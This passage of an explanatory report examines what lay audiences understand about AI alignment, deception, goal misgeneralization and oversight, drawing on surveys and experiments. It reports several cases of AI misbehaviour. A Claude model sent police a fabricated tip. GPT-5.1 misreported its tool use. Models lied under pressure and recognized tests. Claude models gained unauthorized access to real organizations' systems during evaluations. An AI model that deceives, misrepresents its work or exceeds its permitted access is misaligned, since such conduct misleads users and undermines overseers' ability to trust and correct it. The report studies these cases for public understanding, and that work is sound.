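# What lay audiences retain about AI alignment after experts explain it

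## What are experts trying to explain, and what would count as retaining it?

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what its developers and users intend. Researchers in the field worry mainly that a system may deceive people, learn a different goal from the one its developers had in mind, or get past the tests and reviews meant to catch either fault. Because laws and company policies on AI affect everyone, researchers also explain these worries to lay audiences, meaning people with no training or job in AI or computer science. A voter or citizens' panel member who later has to judge a proposal relies on what they retained from that explanation.

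Before measuring how much of an explanation an audience retains, one has to decide what counts as understanding it correctly. This takes some care because alignment researchers use words like "lie" and "goal" more narrowly than most people do.

### The ideas themselves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. These may be the intentions, values or norms of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. Because the definition concerns how a system uses its capabilities, a very capable system can be badly aligned.

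An incident from July 2026 shows the gap between what a model is told and what its developer wants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the model sent the city's police a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the web page contained no description. The tip broke no rule on forms, but Anthropic plainly did not want it.

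The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception broadly, as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a narrower notion that they can test, which is lying. A system lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief, intending the receiver to believe the statement. "Belief" here means the answer a system gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to answer otherwise, though researchers disagree about whether such mental words suit a machine at all. To find a model's belief, Ren and colleagues asked it the same neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no matters they added two indirect questions. To get the statement, they gave the model a task in which honesty conflicted with some other aim. They did not check for intent separately, but they wrote the tasks so that a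 false answer could plausibly mislead somebody. They also left out deception by withholding something true.

In an honest error, by contrast, the belief B is itself false. The poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that answers 9% whenever anyone asks is mistaken, and if it presents the figure as fact, people in the field call that a hallucination. A model that answers 11.4% to a plain question and then puts 4% in a press statement has lied. Accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to lie more often under pressure (the correlation with honesty was −0.60).

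One example from ordinary use is GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The sum might well be right, but the user still comes away with a false belief about where the answer came from, so checking answers for accuracy would not expose the behavior. In a passage that the forum user Jayjader reposted, OpenAI blamed a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

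By the same standard, it is hard to say whether the Philadelphia tip was a lie. A person who wrote it would be lying, but for the model we would have to establish what it otherwise treated as true about the case, and whether it wrote the message to be believed or only to complete a sample form.

Misgeneralization is the idea with the least support from everyday language. It occurs when a system that behaved well in training competently pursues a different goal in new situations. The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program, or agent, to play a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of the screen, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Only the coin earned points, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random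 places, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same points throughout training, so it was impossible to tell from the scores which goal the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues distinguish learning the wrong goal from a failure of capability, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting cannot act competently. They consider the first potentially more dangerous because the agent uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal. The scoring rule was correct, and the problem came from the training examples. When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent did far better. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find it anywhere in the level.

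Any explanation should mention that in the later experiments of *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent trained with the coin always on the right still picked it up in 59% of levels where the coin was elsewhere, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The coin is often on the way, so someone who watched a few rounds would have seen the agent collect it more often than not and might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

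Researchers are still studying this problem beyond that game. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to find out whether an agent's goal can be predicted from its training. A more familiar example may work better for a lay audience. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to use goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in responses where nobody had selected the personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's own output in later training. The similarity to the coin example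 is limited, since a verbal habit is hardly a goal, but the case does show something learned in one setting appearing in another where nobody intended it.

Finally, oversight covers the testing, monitoring and human review that people use to check and correct an AI system. The Philadelphia incident was a failure of oversight as well as of alignment. The police form marked the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

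Williams and colleagues tried a more deliberate form of oversight at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed markedly, the method correctly predicted a rise or a fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. In one case it was badly wrong, predicting 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for the later model GPT-5.4, when the real figure was 35.2. A fair explanation of oversight has to convey both that such checks work and that they miss things.

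### What a study can measure

If an expert tells an audience the coin story and a researcher then hands out a questionnaire, the researcher could be measuring any of five things.

| Measure | A possible question | How someone could score high without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Where did the agent go when the coin had moved? | By remembering the story and missing its point |
| Comprehension | Why did the agent ignore the coin? | By repeating the expert's phrases |
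| Transfer | What might go wrong with this other system, and why? | By a lucky guess, or by suspecting every AI system |
| Attitude | How worried are you about AI systems with the wrong goals? | By having been worried already, or by catching the expert's tone |
| Confidence | How well do you feel you understand this problem? | By finding the talk easy to follow |

Comprehension means being able to state an idea correctly and apply it. A transfer question tests application by presenting a case the explanation never mentioned, and it is the hardest of the five to pass on memory alone. Recall is still useful, because remembering the coin can help a person recover the idea. But a person can remember the runaway agent vividly and still misunderstand it, for example by believing that it disliked coins.

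Attitudes are easy to measure but can be misinterpreted. If average worry rises after a talk, the talk had some effect, but one listener may be more worried because they now see that good scores in training can hide the wrong goal, and another because they have concluded that machines are malicious. Correct understanding also doesn't have to increase worry. A listener who learns that a few rearranged levels largely fixed the coin agent might reasonably leave calmer.

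Agreement has the same weakness. People can endorse "AI systems may pursue unintended goals" because the speaker seemed trustworthy, and a sceptic can explain the researchers' argument accurately and still reject it. Counting agreement as understanding would misclassify the sceptic as not having understood.

### One question, three answers

A transfer question for misgeneralization might read as follows. A city trains an AI system to send repair crews to broken street lights. In the training data and in every test, the streets with broken lights also had the most complaints from residents. The system passes every test. What could still go wrong once the city starts using it, and why?

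A simple scoring scheme gives one point for recognizing that the tests covered only certain situations, one for naming another goal that would have produced the same results, and one for recognizing that the system could pursue that goal competently.

The first respondent writes, "It might have learned to go where the complaints are. You couldn't tell, because in the tests that was always where the broken lights were. In a neighbourhood where nobody complains it would be very efficient at sending crews somewhere else." This answer earns all three points and is also theoretically sound. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general result to the same effect, that when a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, an agent may learn the wrong one, and its behaviour in training need not reveal this.

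The second respondent writes, "It was on its best behaviour so that they would switch it on. Now it can do what it really wants." This answer is anthropomorphic, meaning that it gives the system human motives beyond what the evidence supports. It earns one point for recognising that good test results may not carry over, but it gets the mechanism wrong by explaining misgeneralization as deception. The street-light system conceals nothing and does in use exactly what it did in the tests.

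A scorer should not dismiss that answer too quickly. Williams and colleagues asked a model, GPT-5.2, to sort records of its own conduct into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests and only about 5% of those from real conversations. The researchers warn that a model may behave differently if it infers that it is being evaluated. A respondent who wrote "some systems can tell when they are being tested, and that could affect the results" would deserve credit for naming a real problem, though as an answer about oversight. The second respondent loses points for the secret wish, because the question offers no evidence of one.

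The third writes: "It's only software. It does what they programmed it to do, and they checked it. If the lights stay broken, somebody typed something wrong." This answer is dismissive because it makes the system too simple for the failure to happen, and it scores nothing. It too is partly right, since a bug does seem to have caused calculator hacking. But no one mistyped anything in the coin game, where the points went to exactly the right object, and the respondent's answer can't explain that kind of failure.

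Suppose the same three people also rate their worry from one to seven, and the first gives a four, the second a six and the third a one. These ratings are invented, but their order is plausible. A study that measured only worry would rank the second person as having learned the most, even though that person has the mechanism wrong.

Retention is comprehension that is still there when a researcher tests the same people again after a delay. Suppose 60 out of 100 listeners answer the street-light question correctly on the day of the talk, and 60 out of 100 do so six weeks later. If the second hundred are different people, the match may only reflect who turned up. Even if they are the original hundred, 20 may have forgotten the idea while another 20 picked it up from the news, in which case only 40 of the first 60 retained it. A researcher can see this only by linking each person's two answers.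 Testing them before the talk as well would show how many of the 60 could already answer the question.

Asking people a second time how worried they are cannot show what they have retained, because they may stay worried long after they have forgotten the reason. No published study appears to have taught lay people about deception, misgeneralization and oversight and then tested the same people's comprehension weeks later.

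## What do people think AI systems are before an expert explains them?

Most people who listen to an expert on AI already have some picture of it, most commonly a chatbot. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and 29% named chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 8% thought first of robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*. An expert who opens by saying that AI is not a killer robot is therefore correcting a picture that few people think of first, though more of them may have it somewhere in mind.

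Americans have also heard more about AI than they used to. The share who had heard "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, although Pew dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026. About half of adults don't use chatbots. More than a third of those who do feel extremely or very confident using them, but that doesn't mean they know how chatbots work.

### What happens when a chatbot answers

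The most direct evidence on how people think chatbots work comes from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm. Their write-up focused on attitudes, but they also released the data. In *How do people think AI works?* (2026), the education researcher Punya Mishra used that data to analyze the answers to the survey's knowledge questions.

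| Question | Answer counted as correct | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How did AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is the system doing when it answers? | Guessing which words come next, from patterns it learned: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%; following a prewritten script: 21%; passing on what a person in the background writes: 6% |
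| What does it mean that AI "hallucinates"? | It makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%; too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

The third question had four possible answers, so random guessing would get it right 25% of the time. The survey's margin of error was 3.2 percentage points, which makes the 28% who answered correctly hardly distinguishable from chance. But people were not guessing at random, since 45% chose the database answer. Many seem to have a definite picture of a chatbot as something that fetches stored answers. However, the four shares add up to 100%, so the question apparently had no "don't know" option, and some of the 45% may just have chosen whatever sounded most like a computer.

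Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing guessing words and 44% choosing the database. They were also slightly less likely than non-users to know what hallucination meant (49% against 52%), though that gap is too small to mean much. But frequent users and college graduates did better on the question of how AI systems learn to write, while older people were more inclined to think that programmers wrote the rules.

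One likely reason people learn so little from using chatbots is that a chatbot feels like a search engine, where you type a question and get an answer. In *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models*, a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future center, two thirds of users said they used these systems like search engines. Several people interviewed for *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) described ChatGPT as a tool for mining or scraping data, and interviewees gave similar accounts regardless of how much they said they knew about it.

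The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is partly right. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin includes it in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. Many products also search for documents and add them to the text the model works from. In one test of factual questions that Lin cites, this improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by between 33% and 49%. Even after looking something up, though, a chatbot writes new text, which may not match what it found. Someone who believes it retrieved the exact answer from a database has no reason to check for a mismatch.

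These wrong answers would get in the way of an explanation of alignment at different points. A person who thinks programmers wrote the rules will have trouble with the coin game, because they would assume that an agent that runs past the coin has a rule telling it to. A person who thinks a chatbot fetches exact answers will probably blame a false answer on a bad database entry, which doesn't allow for a system that has the right answer and gives a different one. This is inference, since the knowledge questions did not cover alignment.

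### Is "guessing the next word" the right answer?

Searchlight's answer key is common. The comprehension check in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also counts repeatedly predicting the next word as correct, and counts copying text, using search engines and following strict rules as wrong. Next-word prediction accurately describes the first stage of training. Developers give the model a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next in the text, its penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to one. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties over an enormous amount of text.

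A model trained only to continue text is strange to talk to. Kelsey Piper tried one, GPT-2, for *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* in The Argument. When she asked it who was the president in 1880, it continued her sentence and invented a president who had resigned under fire. It did this because a question like that often runs on into more text in ordinary writing.

Developers train the model further, first on examples of instructions and good responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Lin stresses that this changes the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge, rather than adding a filter on top of a text predictor. Developers can also reward the model for completing a task. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o1 models went beyond earlier ones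 by using rewards for accurate multi-step reasoning. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) treats reinforcement learning as the main reason to drop the phrase. It also cites Anthropic's research on rhyming verse, where a model has to prepare for the rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. The researchers found some of the internal structure that does this and changed the model's output by altering that structure.

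A reader of The Argument raised a serious objection, replying that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage and that later training only shifts which tokens it predicts. This is right as a description of the output, since a finished chatbot still produces its text one token at a time. Scott Alexander responds in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the objection confuses what shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. His AI example is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. This is a next-token task, yet Anthropic found that the model kept track of its position in the line with curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotated to compare quantities.

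Both sides can be right, because one is describing the form of the output and the other how the system arrives at it. The second matters more for alignment. "Guessing the next word" is a good short explanation of why a chatbot can produce fluent nonsense, but it leaves out what later training rewarded, which is where unintended goals can come from. It also leaves out whatever the developer has connected to the model. When a program carries out the model's text as a command and feeds back the result, the model can take actions as well as produce text. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

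A person could therefore choose the answer that Searchlight counted as correct and still be dismissive of AI, reasoning that something that only guesses words can't pursue anything. A fuller answer would be that the system builds its text piece by piece, using patterns from its training text and from later training that rewarded some results over others, and that it may also run searches or other programs. Probably fewer than 28% of people would give that answer unprompted, though a few well-informed respondents may have avoided Searchlight's answer because of the word "guessing".

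### Knowing that AI gets things wrong

People do better when asked whether AI makes mistakes. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, two months after Searchlight. They found that 74% agreed an AI system might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 53% had seen one give a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 40% said they knew what people mean by AI "hallucinating".

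This makes Searchlight's 51% look less alarming, because Searchlight tested whether respondents knew the meaning of a word. Someone who had never heard the word used in this sense might still know that chatbots make things up. Experts would do better to say "makes things up" instead.

Eom and colleagues also included false statements in their survey, which help show whether people simply agree with whatever they are asked. 68% rejected the claim that an AI system connected to the internet will never make things up. People were less sure about what users can do to prevent errors. Just over half rejected the claim that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, while 18% accepted it and 31% took no side. 49% rejected the claim that AI only makes things up when someone uses it in a bad way, and 36% took no side.

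All of this is consistent with the popularity of the database answer, because databases contain mistakes too. People can know that chatbots are often wrong but be mistaken about why.

The item closest to alignment was whether generative AI systems, which produce text or images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% were neutral. Eom and colleagues had already given respondents a definition of AI that included the claims that machines can learn and that some can do what they need to do without human supervision. So the figures don't quite show what people think before any explanation, and agreement might have been higher without the definition.

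Agreeing is understandable, since a chatbot does usually wait for someone to type. But people who hold that view would struggle to explain the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because nobody told the model to send one. Many people still seem to expect trouble. In the same survey, 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 65% agreed that generative AI systems should be "held responsible" for the consequences of their decisions, though some of them may have meant the companies. People can expect harm without any idea how it would happen, which matters when pollsters ask them what to do about it.

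### Thinking, reading and other borrowed words

When people describe AI in their own words instead of answering multiple-choice questions, they often use words that describe human minds. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research group, interviewed people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week. Many said that a chatbot "knows", "understands" or "thinks". Sometimes this was clearly shorthand, but in other cases it seemed to go with a real mistake. Interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they took the links as proof that the answer was accurate and seldom opened them. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

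CNTI says that chatbots answer from patterns, not reasoning, but this is disputed. Lin says that current models can reason over several steps and have "functional" understanding, which roughly means that they can use information appropriately across different tasks. But Lin denies that they have human-like understanding or unified beliefs and intentions. So a listener who says that a chatbot "understood" a question may not be wrong, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the chatbot also cares about the answer.

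*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of people's own descriptions of AI. In each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand Americans completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. They were told that accuracy didn't matter. The researchers grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning into twenty common metaphors, partly by computer and partly by hand.

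No single picture dominated. The most common were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Fewer people pictured a child (4%), a friend (2%) or a thief (0.5%). Only 9% thought of a search engine unprompted, and another 5% of a library, whereas 45% chose the database when Searchlight offered it. The questions and dates differ, but the gap suggests that many people choose looking things up more because it is the most plausible option on a list than because they firmly believe it.

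Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like each metaphor was. They had a language model estimate how probable "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", compared with "it", and took the logarithm of the ratio. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "he is a teacher" sounds more natural than "it is a teacher". By this measure, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and comparisons with computers and search engines became less common. The warmth implied by the metaphors rose by 41%, while the implied competence fell by 8%.

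The data on these trends end in August 2024, and a metaphor is weak evidence of what someone literally believes. One participant compared AI to a librarian who can recite from every book on the shelves. A librarian is a person, but the comparison is about looking things up. Another wrote that AI was a computer predicting the next word and had no understanding, which combines Searchlight's correct answer with a dismissive conclusion. However, the metaphors do seem to be connected with attitudes. A statistical model that included them accounted for 21% of the differences in how much people trusted AI, compared with 12% for a model with only demographics and AI use. That doesn't establish that the metaphors produce the trust, and only an experiment can show whether changing the description changes anything else.

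### AI experts don't always know the terms either

Some people with training or experience in machine learning are also unfamiliar with alignment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. Of these, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. For "scalable oversight", meaning oversight that keeps working as AI systems become more capable than people, the figure was 58%. All of them knew at least a little about machine learning algorithms.

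Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, and 9% of the sample worked in AI safety, so familiarity among AI experts at the time may have been lower than the survey found. On the other hand, respondents rated their own knowledge of a term, and an engineer who has never heard of "scalable oversight" may have dealt with the problem for years under another name.

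The experts also disagreed about what AI is. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, so a lay person who thinks of AI as a tool shares that view with some experts. Thirty-five percent agreed that we can always just turn off a system that behaves badly, and 51% that advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans, and another named the belief that we can turn AI systems off if they behave badly.

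Experts who knew AI safety terms tended to be less relaxed about the risks. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn a system off, compared with 41% of the other experts. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from being unfamiliar with its ideas. That may be so, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

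## Do people understand AI deception the way researchers mean it?

Listeners know that an unfamiliar term like "scalable oversight" needs explaining, but they may not realize that "deceive" does too. Because it is an everyday word, someone who hears that an AI system deceived its testers may feel sure of the meaning while picturing something quite different from what the expert meant.

In a hypothetical case, testers give an AI system a programming puzzle and forbid it to open the file with the answers. It opens the file, copies the answer and reports that it solved the puzzle itself. One listener may think the system made a mistake and lost track of where the answer came from. Another may think its developers built it to mislead, perhaps by training it to look cleverer than it is. A third may think the system had an accurate record of copying the answer and misled the testers without anyone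 telling it to.

When researchers warn about AI deception, they usually mean that the system itself causes someone to believe something false while its internal representation of the truth is different. They can mean this without thinking the system is conscious or hostile to its testers. Listeners who take "deception" to mean a mistake will ask for a more accurate product, while those who think the system was built to mislead will want to punish the company.

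No study appears to have asked lay people which of these meanings they take from a real report of this kind. The closest evidence comes from chatbot users' accounts of their own experience and from experiments with fictional robots. The two seem at first to contradict each other.

### Chatbot users mostly see mistakes

Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom and the United States for *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, then interviewed 12 of them in early 2024. They call deception "banal" when false or misleading output fools people without the machine aiming to fool them. They included only people who said they had received deceptive answers, so the study can't show how common that experience is.

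Participants marked the kinds of deceptive answer they had encountered on the researchers' list. They most often marked oversimplified answers (118 of 220 people), followed by outdated information (104), factual inaccuracies (87), misleading implications (59) and fabricated stories (36). Alignment researchers would normally call an outdated answer an honest error, so these users accepted a much wider meaning of "deceptive". However, the survey supplied that word, and they might not have chosen it themselves.

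Asked who was responsible for misleading output, 50% of survey respondents named ChatGPT's designers, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% its users. Those who blamed the designers could have meant that the designers set out to mislead people or only that they released a faulty product. The interviews suggest the second. Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT has no consciousness and so doesn't deceive on purpose. "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence," said one, an engineer at a robotics company. Eight held the developers responsible, because it was their job to design a system that checks its data and chooses good sources. A solicitor said that people train some AI systems to spread misleading information, but did not think ChatGPT was one of them.

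Only six interviewees offered an explanation of why ChatGPT gives deceptive answers. One suspected errors in the training data, and another thought it misread words in the question. Three thought it was trying to produce something that sounded right, whether or not it was true. Those three are probably the best prepared for an expert's explanation, because they attribute the problem to the system's aim. Someone who thinks this way could understand "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 behaved as if it had run a search.

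Twelve people is a small sample, and in early 2024 most users had seen ChatGPT do little except write text. They saw a wrong answer and couldn't tell whether the system would have given the right one in another setting, so "mistake" was a sensible guess. But nine of the twelve reasoned that a machine can't deceive because it isn't conscious, which would rule out deception whatever a test showed. A person who holds that view will take every later report of AI deception as a report of a malfunction.

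### Robots in stories can lie

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, the philosopher Markus Kneer (2021) got a very different result by asking about a robot. He had 333 Americans read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. In some versions Ken is an experienced employee, and in others an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and does not want anyone to disturb her, and tells the guest that she is not in the hotel. In half the versions she is in her office. In the rest she has gone out without Ken knowing, which makes the statement accidentally true.

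When the statement was false, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% still said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants blamed the human and the robot about equally.

In every version, roughly three quarters or more of people said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. When his statement happened to be true, fewer than 20% thought he had actually deceived anyone, yet most still called it a lie. So for most people, whether a statement is a lie seems to depend on what the speaker thinks and is trying to do. A minority may call a statement a lie without requiring intent to deceive, because when the statement was false, about ten percentage points more people said that Ken lied than said that he meant to deceive. A reviewer of Kneer's article suggested that these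 people saw Ken as indifferent to what the guest believed.

This is close to the definition of lying that Ren and colleagues used to test language models, so an expert doesn't have to teach people a new meaning of "lie". It is harder to judge whether a particular machine meets the conditions, and Kneer's readers didn't have to, because the story stated what the robot "thinks". The experiment shows that people will call a machine a liar if they accept that it has thoughts and makes decisions, but not whether they believe this of ChatGPT. People also attribute mental states to machines more readily in some settings than in others. Kneer cites an experiment in which participants accepted a machine's painting as art but would not say that the machine had wanted to paint it.

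Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) studied when people suspect that a human is behind a machine's behaviour, which neither earlier study shows. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, they gave 498 people one of three stories and asked whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive and whether anyone else had been deceptive.

| What the robot does | Called it deceptive | Named no other deceiver | Most common other deceiver |
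|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | 93 of 169 | 132 | Programmer or developer: 36 |
| Films a guest in a holiday home while appearing only to clean | 117 of 161 | 32 | Owner or manager: 111 |
| Complains to a fellow shop worker that it will be sore, although it can't feel anything | 92 of 166 | 123 | Programmer or creator: 21 |

In the filming story, the owner has an obvious use for the video, and most people named the owner as a deceiver. The shop story also has humans behind the robot, since a research group placed it there to see how workers would respond and designed its conversation to help it bond with them. Only one participant named the researchers. People seem to look for a human deceiver when the story includes someone with a motive, and otherwise consider only the robot. However, the question asked about "anyone else",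 so people who thought nobody had deceived anyone would also have named no other deceiver. When asked how they would justify the robot's behaviour, 46 people who read the shop story mentioned its programming or said that a robot can't deceive.

The studies suggest that people have no settled view of whether machines deceive and instead respond to the details of each case. A chatbot's wrong answer looks like a mistake, a hidden camera looks like the owner's doing, and a robot that "knows" one thing and says another looks like a liar. An expert who tells a story about AI deception therefore influences whether listeners see deception by choosing which details to include. These judgments also affect whom people blame. Kneer warns that people who blame a robot may excuse the humans who use it, and cites an earlier experiment that found this effect.

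### Are researchers entitled to say "believes" and "wants"?

Judging whether a lay person has understood AI deception correctly requires a position on what mental words such as "deceive" mean when applied to AI, and researchers disagree about that. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it.

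Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, which they say relies too much on anecdotes and often lacks control conditions. They accept that AI systems might scheme, and want better evidence because the danger could be serious. They think researchers should be careful with the word "deception" unless they have shown that the system privately had the facts right. They also argue that a model's ability to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations doesn't justify saying it "knows" it is being tested. A program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether the computer it runs on is indoors. The same objection applies to GPT-5.2's success at sorting records of its own conduct.

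Another comparison is with an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires. *AI and World Models* (2026) takes the firmer position that language models do not have mental states, and that most people's dealings with chatbots rest on the false assumption that they do.

Some researchers reply that describing AI systems in mental terms is often useful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in saying that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it will do. For example, a programmer may notice that Gemini, Google's model, "thinks" the project uses one software tool when it uses another. The programmer can correct this in the next prompt and get better answers without settling whether Gemini is conscious. Even Summerfield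 and colleagues, in praising a well-controlled experiment by Anthropic, write that a model "believed" it would be retrained.

Incidents from 2026 give this reply some support. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three real organizations' systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model, Mythos 5, kept writing that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't, and continued the task. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that another model recognized that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and stopped its attack. Anyone who took those statements as beliefs could have predicted which model would stop. But these are only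 two cases, and as Summerfield and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning may only partly reflect what produces its behaviour.

Smith and colleagues also examine where the approach fails. We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a good idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. A model's beliefs also change with the prompt. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they struggled to get it to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt might have changed what Gemini believed, in which case it was wrong about its identity but wasn't lying.

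They also looked at the test scenarios that Ren and colleagues wrote. In one, the model has to play a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing a novel, describing how it snapped to attention before it gave its false assurance. When the researchers asked models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. Models trained with more computing power lied more often under pressure, but some of the extra lies may have been role-play by models that recognized the scenario as fiction.

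None of the listener's three readings covers another kind of deception. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The owner now has a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts because of what the opponent will think. One can test whether a dog is more like the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can similarly test an AI system by changing what its listener knows and seeing whether the system's statements change.

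Calculator hacking looks more like the dog example, since OpenAI says training had accidentally rewarded it. The model didn't simply get the sum wrong, nobody at OpenAI wanted it to mislead users, and we need not suppose that it planned to. A lay person who said "it may just have picked up a habit that fools people" would have understood this better than someone who confidently chose any of the three readings. Such habits can do real harm, but developers can usually find and correct them by measuring behaviour. That may not work on a system that changes its behaviour when someone is measuring it, which is why researchers worry more about planned deception.

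### How one incident reached the public

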